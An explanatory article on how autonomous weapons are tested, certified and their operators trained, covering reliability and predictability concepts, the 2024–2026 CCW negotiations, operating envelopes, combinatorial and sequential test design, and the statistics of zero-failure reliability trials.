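# Testing, certifying and training operators for autonomous weapons

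## What reliability, predictability and understandability mean for an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The idea predates the current debate about artificial intelligence. For decades, warships have carried guns that, in automatic mode, fire at incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Several armed forces own loitering munitions, which are small uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until their sensors detect a target to dive into. Many newer designs recognise targets with learned software, which engineers train on example images or signals instead of writing the rules by hand.

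Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, so whoever buys, authorises or launches it has to know beforehand how it will behave. Armed forces try to find this out by testing the weapon, then certify it for use based on the results and train operators in what they have learned. The qualities they look for are usually called reliability, predictability and understandability. A weapon can have one of these without the others, and each requires different evidence.

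### From activation to engagement

Some munitions, such as the Israeli Harpy, hunt air-defence radars. (This account is simplified, and details differ between models.) Before launch, an officer judges that enemy radars are probably in a certain valley, picks the search area, sets a time limit, chooses from a library the radar signals that count as hostile, and gives the order. The munition flies to the valley and circles. When its receiver picks up a transmission, the software measures features such as the frequency and the spacing of the pulses and compares them with the library. If the match passes a set threshold, the munition turns towards the source, dives and detonates. If it finds no match in time, it ditches or destroys itself. A munition that hunts vehicles works in much the same way, but it uses a camera instead of the receiver and a learned classifier instead of the signal library.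 The classifier is a program that sorts images into classes such as "tank" and "lorry".

After launch, nobody chooses which transmitter to strike or checks whether an ambulance has parked beside the radar. Nobody judges whether this particular match is good enough either, because an engineer set the threshold, perhaps years earlier, without knowing of this valley. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, described such weapons as ones where a machine determines where, when and against what force is applied. That is a fair description of the last step, but it understates how much the officer decided in advance by choosing the valley, the hour and the library.

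Some autonomous weapons keep a radio link to a supervising operator, who watches the system and can stop or override it but does not perform each action. The link adds a chance to catch an error, provided the enemy does not jam it and the operator notices in time.

### Three qualities that come apart

Reliability is the probability that the system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee the system's actions and their effects in given circumstances. Understandability is how well a given person can grasp why the system acts as it does and what it can and cannot do. The engineer who built the classifier and the corporal who launches the munition understand the weapon to different degrees, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is understandable without specifying to whom.

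A heat-seeking weapon that always flies at the nearest hot object would be easy to understand, and anyone who knew where the hot objects were could predict what it would hit. But it would be unreliable at destroying tanks, because the nearest hot object might be a burning car or a field kitchen.

Suppose a learned classifier sorts 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly, so its reliability on the test set is 99%. If all 100 mistakes fall among the 200 images with snow on the ground, the classifier is wrong half the time in snow and has made no mistakes elsewhere, and a commander who knows this can choose not to use it in snow. If the mistakes are instead scattered across the set with no pattern that anyone can find, reliability is the same, but the commander knows only that about one image in a hundred will be misclassified and cannot tell which.

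A known error rate is still useful because it predicts results over many uses, even though it can't predict the result of the next one. Artillery shells scatter too, but gunners know the size and shape of the scatter and can keep their own troops and nearby villages outside it. That scatter follows from ballistics, which also hold in the next valley. The classifier's 1% error rate was measured on a particular set of images, and it may not hold in the next valley if the scenes there look different. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to train or test a learned component and what the component meets in use.

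A weapon can also be understandable without being predictable, or predictable without being understandable. A designer may give a munition a random search path so that air defences cannot anticipate it. She understands the mechanism completely but cannot say where the munition will be in ten minutes. A crew, on the other hand, may know from long experience how a classifier behaves without knowing why. That experience works well until circumstances change. The crew then needs some grasp of the causes, because past cases alone are a poor basis for predicting unfamiliar ones.

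*The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, draws a further distinction that matters for all testing. Whether a machine performs as it did in earlier trials is a separate question from whether anyone can foresee its particular actions and their effects in a changing environment. For example, the radar hunter's matching software may be a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same signal. But the officer still does not know which radar will transmit first, and therefore does not know where the explosion will be or who will be near it.

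Part of this uncertainty is inherent in the weapon's purpose, because an officer who knew exactly where the radar was could use an ordinary guided missile. Laboratory tests of the software can't remove this uncertainty, but a commander can reduce it without changing the software by limiting the weapon to a smaller search area and a shorter search time, so that less can change between the decision to launch and the strike.

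### Why reliability belongs to a task and a user

A weapon's reliability is defined for a particular task under stated conditions, so "99% reliable" does not describe a fixed property of the weapon, like its weight. A small calculation shows how much the figure depends on the task and conditions.

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of tanks as tanks and 99% of lorries as lorries, and that munitions attack whatever it labels a tank. Over a battlefield with 100 tanks and 100 lorries, it will on average pick out 99 tanks and one lorry, so 99% of the attacks are correct. Over a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 lorries it will on average pick out 9.9 tanks and 10 lorries. About half the attacks now hit the wrong vehicle, with the same software and the same error rates. In general, if *s* is the share of tanks that the classifier recognises, *f* the share of lorries that it mistakes for tanks, and *T*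 and *L* the numbers of tanks and lorries in the search area, then

share of correct attacks = *sT* / (*sT* + *fL*).

The manufacturer can work on *s* and *f*, but the person who chooses where and when to launch determines *T* and *L*. This is one strong reason to tie reliability to a user as well as to a task. A crew will also check for civil radars before launching if they know that their signal library confuses a certain civil radar with a hostile one, but not otherwise. Where an operator supervises the system, correct performance also depends on how many of its errors that person catches.

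A reliability figure for an autonomous weapon is almost meaningless without the conditions it applies to. People often quote reliability figures for fuzes and engines without mentioning a user. This is sound for a fuze, because the conditions that matter (temperature, shock, age) are few enough to write down and change little from one unit to another. But target recognition depends on light, weather, camouflage, wreckage, passing traffic and an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

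The operating envelope specifies the conditions (place, weather, targets, bystanders, enemy action, duration) for which the system is intended. It puts what diplomats and lawyers call the "anticipated circumstances of use" into a form that somebody can test. Coverage is the share of the envelope about which the tests give information, so five hundred flawless trials in daylight provide no coverage of use at night.

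### What testing, certification and training contribute

The evidence comes from two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, while the weapon is still being built, engineers look for faults and check the system against its specification. For the radar hunter, they might play thousands of recorded signals into the receiver on a bench, varying one feature at a time to see where the matching fails. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it does its job in a mission. A regular crew would plan a search from imperfect intelligence and launch the weapon on a range with decoys and civil transmitters. Bench tests are cheap enough to repeat and good for finding the causes of faults. Operational trials can reveal problems that bench tests cannot, such as a crew misreading the planning screen, but they are expensive and therefore few.

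Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that armed forces may use a system in a stated configuration, for stated tasks and under stated conditions. It sets limits on the weapon's use and makes somebody answerable for them, but adds no new facts about the weapon. Applicants may submit an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Part of that argument may rest on run-time assurance, in which a simple, separately checked monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to exceed set limits, such as the edge of the search area. In a separate legal review, a state uses the same evidence to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

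Training teaches operators the limits they have to observe. A classifier that fails in snow is safe in winter only if the crew know about that failure. Supervising operators also have to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what it fails to report. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. An operator who distrusts a reliable system and overrides its correct outputs is also badly calibrated.

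### What states have agreed

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) negotiated a draft that changed from session to session. The 18 December 2025 version, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), expresses much of the reasoning above in diplomatic language, though the experts had agreed to it only provisionally.

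Under that version, nobody may use such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires in the circumstances of use. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, all of which the officer with the radar hunter can also restrict. They should ensure that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do, through guidance, training and testing that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". Personnel should learn the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". A separate paragraph calls for measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

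The words "reliable" and "predictable" do not occur in it. Later drafts added them, and delegates argued about them in the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes an automatic transcript of the dispute. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates, among others, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the draft required. Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", and the United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently", adding that "predictable" and "explainable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine, which was at war, thought the requirement was common sense, since any responsible user has an interest in a weapon that behaves reliably. The delegates also disagreed about simulations. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted them to be realistic, while the United Kingdom wanted to ask for them only "when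 necessary", arguing that other methods may establish how a weapon will perform.

The demand for a qualifier addressed a real difficulty, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. An unqualified requirement of predictability would either rule out artillery or have no clear meaning. Adding "sufficiently" avoids this problem and leaves each state to decide how much predictability is enough.

The report that the group adopted by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026 no longer contained these words. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, listed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions and held Russia, the United States and certain other states responsible. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, relaying a *Washington Post* report based on three people familiar with the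 negotiations and documents, likewise says that Russia and the United States had "predictable" and "reliable" removed. According to that report, they also struck out a provision requiring a person to check certain targets identified by artificial intelligence before a strike. Austria later complained of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, which it did not name.

The underlying idea survived better than the vocabulary. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later. He said that its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also confirmed that prohibitions under humanitarian law remain in the text. A statement by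 Türkiye, in a United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, still refers to legal reviews. The chair did not go through the measures one by one, so his summary does not show whether the passages on realistic simulation, training and automation bias kept their December wording. The December draft is therefore not a reliable source for the final wording. That is in the adopted report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

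The adopted text also characterises the weapons it covers by what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair explained before the adoption that a weapon still fits the description when people give it a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to engage. A weapon that hunts radars using a library of signals fits the description. The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

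Two months later, the treaty's Review Conference had to decide what to do with the text. It ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Anews reported that the options may include a binding protocol. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The new instrument also needs consensus.

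The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has based its case against unpredictable weapons on duties that attackers already have. They must distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions. Each duty requires them to judge what an attack will do before they launch it. Someone who cannot foresee what the weapon will strike cannot make that judgement, even if the attack happens to turn out well.

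Opponents of new rules can accept nearly all of this and still argue that if humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate, a special prohibition adds nothing. Russia told the conference's preparatory committee in September that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also said, without giving the committee any evidence, that the weapons can significantly reduce harm. Türkiye insisted that the agreed language on control and human judgement sets no legal standard beyond existing law.

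The two sides disagree less about whether an unpredictable weapon is lawful than about who decides when a weapon counts as unpredictable. Existing law sets no threshold and prescribes no test. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and on this point the ICRC's supporters seem to have the stronger argument, although a treaty that said only "sufficiently predictable" would leave much the same room for differing interpretations. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. For at least the next two years, the tests a weapon has to pass will depend on national rules such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09.

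## Describing the anticipated circumstances of use and choosing test cases

Someone has to describe an autonomous weapon's operating envelope before anyone can choose tests for it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives detailed advice on both steps. It is written mainly for government teams that test military systems independently of the manufacturer. It is guidance rather than a directive, and it does not guarantee that its methods are sufficient.

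### Writing the envelope

The work starts with a list of everything that could change how the weapon behaves. The Department of Defense groups such factors under weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces. Each group is large. Weather alone includes cloud, rain, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun, while clutter ranges from parked vehicles to wildlife and bystanders. Testers then set a range for each factor and record what lies outside it. For a munition that hunts vehicles with a camera, part of the result might look like this (the values are invented):

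| Factor | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Open farmland | Towns (failed in trials), forest (untested) |
| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Dusk and night (untested) |
| Weather | Visibility above 3 km, no snow | Snow (failed in trials), fog (untested) |
| Clutter | Up to 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre | Busy roads, vehicle parks |
| Bystanders | No known gathering in the search area | Markets, columns of refugees |
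| Friendly forces | None in the search area | Any friendly vehicle |
| Jamming | Loss of satellite navigation for up to two minutes | Longer loss, false navigation signals |
| Deception | Camouflage nets, two known types of decoy | Any other decoy |

The last column separates conditions in which the weapon failed from conditions in which nobody has tested it. In an emergency, a commander might reasonably use the weapon in untested conditions, but could hardly justify using it in conditions where it is known to fail.

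The entries also have to be specific enough to check. A crew can measure whether visibility exceeds 3 km, but two officers may disagree about whether the weather is "good". Too much detail is also a problem, because every extra factor multiplies the number of possible tests. The Department of Defense warns about both errors, and about designing a weapon before working out how forces will use it.

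Coverage is the share of the anticipated circumstances of use that has been tested, so testers can raise it by testing more or by narrowing those circumstances. If a weapon performs badly in a winter trial, excluding snow is easy and legitimate, but it leaves some armies with a weapon they can't use for months of the year.

### What war adds

Engineers who build self-driving cars write a similar document, called the operational design domain, which sets out the roads, speeds, weather and times of day the system is designed for. A company can begin with a few well-mapped districts, record what its cars encounter there, and add rain or motorways once it has enough data. Armed forces can rarely do the same, because they can't spend years testing on the enemy's territory.

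An enemy will look for conditions in which an autonomous weapon fails. Suppose that smoke, a low sun and a certain pattern of netting together defeat a classifier, and that this combination occurs by chance in one scene out of 10,000. If it arose only by chance, it would barely affect the average error rate. But an enemy who discovers it can put smoke and netting around every vehicle and wait until the sun is low, which makes the combination common. Testers therefore can't weight conditions only by how often they occur naturally, as they might for a car. They can list the countermeasures they know about and set ranges for them, but the enemy has no reason to stay within those ranges.

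### Why nobody can test every combination

Ten factors with four levels each (four kinds of terrain, four of light, and so on) give 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each combination once, at one flight an hour, day and night, would take about 120 years. The Department of Defense says an autonomous system may encounter billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios. With four levels per factor, the number of combinations passes a billion at 15 factors and a trillion at 20.

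Computers can simulate far more cases than testers can run on a range. But methods that examine huge numbers of circumstances simplify them, so someone has to check the simplifications against field results. The most realistic trials are slow and expensive, so testers have to choose a small set of cases for them. The methods for choosing these cases differ in the kind of fault they are likely to expose.

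### Testing every pair

A covering array is a list of tests that includes, at least once, every combination of levels for any two factors, or for any three or more. For example, three factors with two levels each (day or night, bare ground or snow, jamming off or on) have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of levels from different factors. The last column contains invented hit rates for a second calculation below.

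| Run | Light | Ground | Jamming | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Bare | Off | 95% |
| 2 | Day | Snow | On | 75% |
| 3 | Night | Bare | On | 75% |
| 4 | Night | Snow | Off | 55% |

Three factors form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of levels, for a total of 12. Each run contains three of these, so at least four runs are needed to include all 12. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors with five levels each have about 95 trillion combinations, but the reference entry *Combinatorial Testing* reports that as few as 45 tests can cover every pair.

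A covering array is good at exposing faults that depend on few factors but can miss faults that depend on more. A weapon that fails only at night, in snow and under jamming would pass all four runs above, because none of them combines all three conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations, for a given number of factors, that appear in a set. By this measure the four runs cover 100% of pairs but only 50% of triples, so "100% coverage" means little unless the number of factors is given. Testers must also divide continuous quantities such as distance into levels, and they may miss a failure that occurs between two levels.

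Designed experiments use similar tables, but to measure how much each factor changes the hit rate. Testers repeat each run often enough to estimate its hit rate, then calculate each factor's effect. In the example, the average hit rate is 75% both with and without jamming, so jamming appears harmless.

The table hides a real effect of jamming. Its hit rates assume that jamming lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, and that night and snow together lower it by 40, though neither has any effect alone. Run 4 has no jamming but combines night and snow, which lowers the average without jamming and masks the effect of jamming. All eight runs would separate the two effects, giving averages of 65% with jamming and 85% without. Short designs can measure the separate effects of many factors cheaply, but only if the testers are right about which factors do not interact.

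### How many factors a failure needs

The evidence for using covering arrays comes from ordinary software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined reports of failures and counted how many conditions had to coincide to cause each one. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing every pair of settings would have caught this failure.

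Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) attributed roughly 40% of a web server's failures to a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% to two values together. In the six studies that NIST lists, no failure needed more than four to six factors, although one of the studies used errors that researchers had planted. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect. With four possible values per factor, such a set needs at least 256 runs for four-way combinations and 4,096 for six-way ones, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a missile range.

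A plausible reason the pattern holds for ordinary programs is that programmers write branches that check a few conditions at a time, and a fault in a branch shows up when those conditions are met. An image classifier has no such branches for snow or smoke. It combines thousands of pixel values, and several slight changes, each harmless alone, may add up to a wrong label.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) examined whether models that answer questions about pictures fail when two kinds of damage are combined, even if they pass with each alone. It used 1,500 pairs of pictures and questions, with five kinds of damage to the picture (such as blur) and five to the wording (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. Each pair therefore had 40 tests with one kind of damage and 400 that combined picture and wording damage. In two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed all 40 single tests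 failed at least one of the 400 combinations, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. One model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question was mildly garbled, but answered "brown" when both were.

Testing only the harshest conditions missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed the 25 strongest combinations, 11–14% failed on a milder one. Covering arrays did worse than their record in software suggested. With 25 tests per question, arrays that covered every pair found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, starting with the strongest damage found 65–68%, and an order based on where other models had failed found about 80%.

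These models are not target recognisers, and the test was severe, since a single failure in 400 attempts was enough to count a question as vulnerable. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result on five classification tasks, including traffic signs and objects in street scenes. They measured accuracy under one and two distortions, such as blur and changes in brightness, and trained a second model to predict accuracy under three and four. The second model's aggregate error was below 7%, but its error reached about 11 percentage points where all three distortions were strong.

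Both results can be true, because they concern different quantities. Arif and colleagues predicted average accuracy over many images, which seems to decline fairly smoothly as distortions accumulate. Wan and Wang followed individual questions, and the failures on these were scattered among the combinations. Testing a weapon against single factors and pairs may therefore give a decent estimate of how many targets a large salvo will misidentify in a hazy dusk. Such tests are much weaker evidence that the weapon will not misidentify a particular vehicle, and an enemy who can try many combinations needs to find only one that causes an error.

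### Letting results choose the next test

A covering array fixes every run in advance, whereas sequential testing uses the results so far to choose what to test next. The Department of Defense advises starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, such as the target detector and its camera. Testers then drop conditions in which the component clearly succeeds or fails, since more tests would teach them little, and spend the costly trials on the conditions in between. If a realistic trial contradicts the cheap batch, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation, which testers repair before running the batch again.

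Using simulation to choose which conditions to test live saves a great deal of effort, but a faulty simulation can lead testers to skip the trials that would have revealed the fault. If it wrongly shows that the detector copes easily with wet roads, for example, testers may drop wet roads from the programme. A few randomly chosen live trials in the discarded conditions offer some protection. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) similarly recommends adding random tests to covering arrays, because a fault may depend on more factors than the array combines.

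Automated boundary search concentrates tests where a system's behaviour changes sharply. Suppose a detector recognises a tank at 2 km but misses it at 4 km. The program tries 3 km, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and after ten steps it has narrowed the limit to about two metres. Real detectors become less reliable gradually as distance increases, so each step needs repeated trials. With many factors, the boundary becomes a many-dimensional surface, and the software uses statistical methods to pick points where the results vary most.

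The search efficiently finds the edge of a region in which the weapon works, which shows testers where to test real hardware. It is poor at finding isolated pockets of failure well inside that region, such as the scattered failures that Wan and Wang found, because nearby results give no sign of them. The search also needs a simulation that is accurate near the edge, where engineers often have the least data.

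### Finding what the list left out

All these methods combine factors already written down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can help find missing ones. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as a strike on a civilian radar. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls the weapon and what information comes back. Next, they ask how each command could be dangerous if it is given, not given, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, continued too long or stopped too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

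When analysts consider timing for the radar-hunting munition, they might identify a case in which an abort command arrives after the dive has begun. They might then look for causes and find that the operator's screen shows the munition's position several seconds late. They would then add radio delay, which a table of weather and terrain would not have included, to the list of factors.

The Department of Defense reports that experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft that was controlled by a neural network and had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The experts found 50 further safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the software and a human, and their work led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. These findings are good evidence that the earlier processes had left gaps, but they don't show how many accidents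 the changes prevented. STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who takes part. For example, a team without an electronic-warfare specialist may well overlook jamming.

Failure-path testing starts with possible faults and traces their effects through the system. Testers cut the radio link, feed in corrupted sensor data, fill the memory or crash a process, and check whether the weapon recovers or shuts down in a controlled way. They can automate many of these tests and repeat them after every software change. The method finds bad error handling, but testers can't map every failure path, and some faults produce no symptom until long after the test. It also catches few recognition errors, because a classifier can label an ambulance as an armoured vehicle with high confidence without crashing a process or triggering an error message.

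### When the weapon leaves its envelope

However carefully testers choose their cases, some weapons will end up outside the envelope, for example when fog comes in or a munition drifts over a town. A self-driving car in this position can usually slow down and stop. A munition in the air can return if it has enough fuel and a means of landing, or it can ditch or destroy itself, though the wreckage may fall on someone. Holding fire is often the safest choice, but a ship's gun that stops firing when visibility drops leaves the crew exposed to the incoming missile. The envelope therefore has to specify a fallback for each limit, and testers have to push the weapon past those limits deliberately to see whether the fallback works.

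A fallback can begin only after something detects that the weapon has crossed a limit. The Department of Defense recommends a run-time assurance monitor for this, but calls it "a significant challenge" to define a boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. The difficulty depends on the factor being monitored. A clock and a navigation receiver can enforce limits on time and place, unless the enemy fakes the satellite signals, and a simple sensor can measure light.

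Civilian traffic and decoys are much harder to detect. The munition can count civilian vehicles only by recognising them, and recognition is the function most likely to fail outside the operating envelope. If the classifier mistakes decoys for tanks, it will count them as tanks and report no decoys. Engineers can add a program that flags images unlike the training data, but that program also makes mistakes, and decoys are designed to look like the real tanks in that data.

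Before launch, the crew have to check any conditions that the weapon can't measure. Their information becomes less reliable while the munition flies, since a market that was empty at dawn may be full by nine. If the crew can't check a condition either, excluding it in the written description of use gives no protection, and testers should treat it as part of the operating envelope and test the weapon in it.

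## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose a munition attacks the right target in ten trials out of ten. A weapon that fails one time in ten would do this about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35), so the perfect record does little to rule out a weapon that unreliable. A longer run of successes is stronger evidence. A short formula gives the length needed to support a given claim, but it rests on assumptions that are hard to meet when testing autonomous weapons.

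### The zero-failure formula

If each trial succeeds with probability *R* and the trials are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers pick a confidence level *C*, often 95%, and choose *n* so that a weapon with a reliability of exactly *R* would get through without a failure at most 1 − *C* of the time. Setting *R*<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

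*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

rounded up to a whole trial. For a claim of 99% at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005, so *n* is 298.1 and the testers need 299 trials.

| Reliability claimed (95% confidence) | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

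Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, and each extra nine of reliability requires ten times as many. The last column uses the probability of at most one failure, which is *R*<sup>*n*</sup> + *n*(1 − *R*)*R*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two.

Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure and add 174 more to reach 473. A weapon that is only 99% reliable can then pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

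The confidence level means that a weapon less than 99% reliable would rarely have passed the test. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the weapon is at least 99% reliable. Good weapons also often fail the test. One that is 99.5% reliable gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable still fails the test about one time in four. A manufacturer therefore needs a weapon much more reliable than the claim requires, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

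A claim also has to specify what counts as a trial. Suppose a munition examines 500 civilian vehicles during each search and wrongly attacks one vehicle in 10,000. It is 99.99% reliable per vehicle, but if the errors are independent, about 4.9% of its searches will include at least one wrong attack. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99.99% reliability even though the commander needs to know the error rate per search.

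### What live firing can support

Solving the formula for *R* gives the reliability that a perfect record supports, *R* = (1 − *C*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>. At 95% confidence, three hits in three trials support a claim of only 37% reliability, and ten hits in ten trials support 74%.

Missile programmes often have to work with only a few trials. FlightGlobal reported that the AARGM-ER, an American anti-radar missile, succeeded in one of three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal year 2025. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, does not expect initial operational testing until after the missile reaches initial operational capability, planned for early fiscal year 2027.

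DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also lists the tests of the US missile-defence system. From January to September 2025, crews fired live interceptors in two of the listed events. Most of the others were tracking exercises, simulated engagements, ground tests or cyber tests. DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases across all the weapons and equipment it evaluated that year, and it lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of 28 reports.

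The comparison with 299 somewhat understates these programmes' evidence, because a live shot yields much more than a hit or a miss. Instruments record the whole flight, and engineers can compare the recording with their simulation's predictions. DOT&E wants intercept tests partly for this. But the argument for the weapon's reliability then depends on the simulation, and the few shots serve mainly to check it.

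At an assumed $1 million each, 299 missiles would cost $299 million, whereas 299 drones at an assumed $2,000 each would cost about $600,000. Drone trials are more likely to be limited by a lack of realistic surroundings, since few ranges can offer hundreds of different streets, crowds and decoys.

### Trials that do not resemble the war

The formula assumes that the trials randomly sample the conditions in which forces will use the weapon. Suppose a munition fails in 1% of attacks over open ground and in 10% of attacks in clutter. If 90% of the trials take place over open ground and the rest in clutter, the average failure rate in the trials is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In a war where half the attacks are in clutter, the same munition fails in 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% of attacks.

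Testers can correct for this with an operational profile, which lists conditions and the share of use they expect in each. They measure the failure rate *f* in each condition, multiply it by that condition's share *w*, and add the results. A commander who expects a different kind of war can change the shares without ordering new trials.

The weighted figure is weakest as evidence about conditions with few trials. If only 30 of 299 failure-free trials take place in clutter, those 30 support a claim of about 90% reliability there, so the weapon might still fail in clutter nearly one time in ten. Supporting a 99% claim separately for each of ten conditions takes 299 failure-free trials in each, or 2,990 in total.

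The shares are a bigger problem, because nobody knows them for a future war. In a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues doubt that statistical sampling can cover complex autonomous systems at all (*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, 2018). They argue that the distributions testers would have to sample from are probably unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". Testers can avoid the shares by reporting the failure rate in the worst condition instead of the average. That rate does not depend on how often the enemy chooses that condition, but it still covers only the conditions that testers thought to include.

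Many sensible tests, such as covering arrays and boundary searches, pick unusual or difficult cases on purpose. Testers can't simply put the results into the formula, because it assumes the cases were drawn at random. Demonstrations can instead be biased toward easy cases. DOT&E complains that the US Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than for operational realism.

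The trials must also be independent. Three hundred flights against the same ten tanks on one dry afternoon are not, because a classifier that recognises a tank in a certain light will probably recognise it again a minute later. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If trials come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten afternoons with 30 flights each, at a correlation of 0.5, count as about 19 independent flights.

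Finally, every trial must use the same version of the weapon. If an engineer repairs a fault after trial 200, the repaired weapon is, strictly speaking, a new one with no trial record. A software update to a weapon in service creates the same problem.

### A hundred munitions with the same fault

Suppose a force launches 100 munitions with identical software on each mission, and each is 99% reliable. If they fail independently, an average of one fails per mission, and the chance that all 100 fail is practically zero.

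Suppose instead that one mission in a hundred takes place in conditions the software can't handle, such as low winter sun on wet roads. Every munition errs in that mission and none errs in the other 99. Each munition is still 99% reliable and the average is still one error per mission. But the errors now happen together, with 100 munitions attacking the wrong objects on the same day.

Testing munitions one at a time cannot show whether they fail independently or together, because a single munition fails once in a hundred trials either way. Firing them in salvos can show this, but each mission then counts as one trial. Three flawless missions with 100 munitions each give 300 successes, but if failures are fully shared, they support a claim of only 37% reliability, the same as three single shots.

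Real munitions fall somewhere between the extremes. Motors and fuzes break more or less independently, and each munition's sensors record the scene from a slightly different angle. But Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to have identical failure modes, and warn that failures could occur simultaneously across a whole force. This seems right for learned software, since copying a classifier also copies its errors. Human gunners make mistakes too, but a thousand of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

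Shared failure also weakens the usual remedy of sending a second munition. Two munitions that each fail 1% of the time will both fail in 0.01% of attacks if their failures are independent, but in 1% of attacks if a shared fault makes them fail together.

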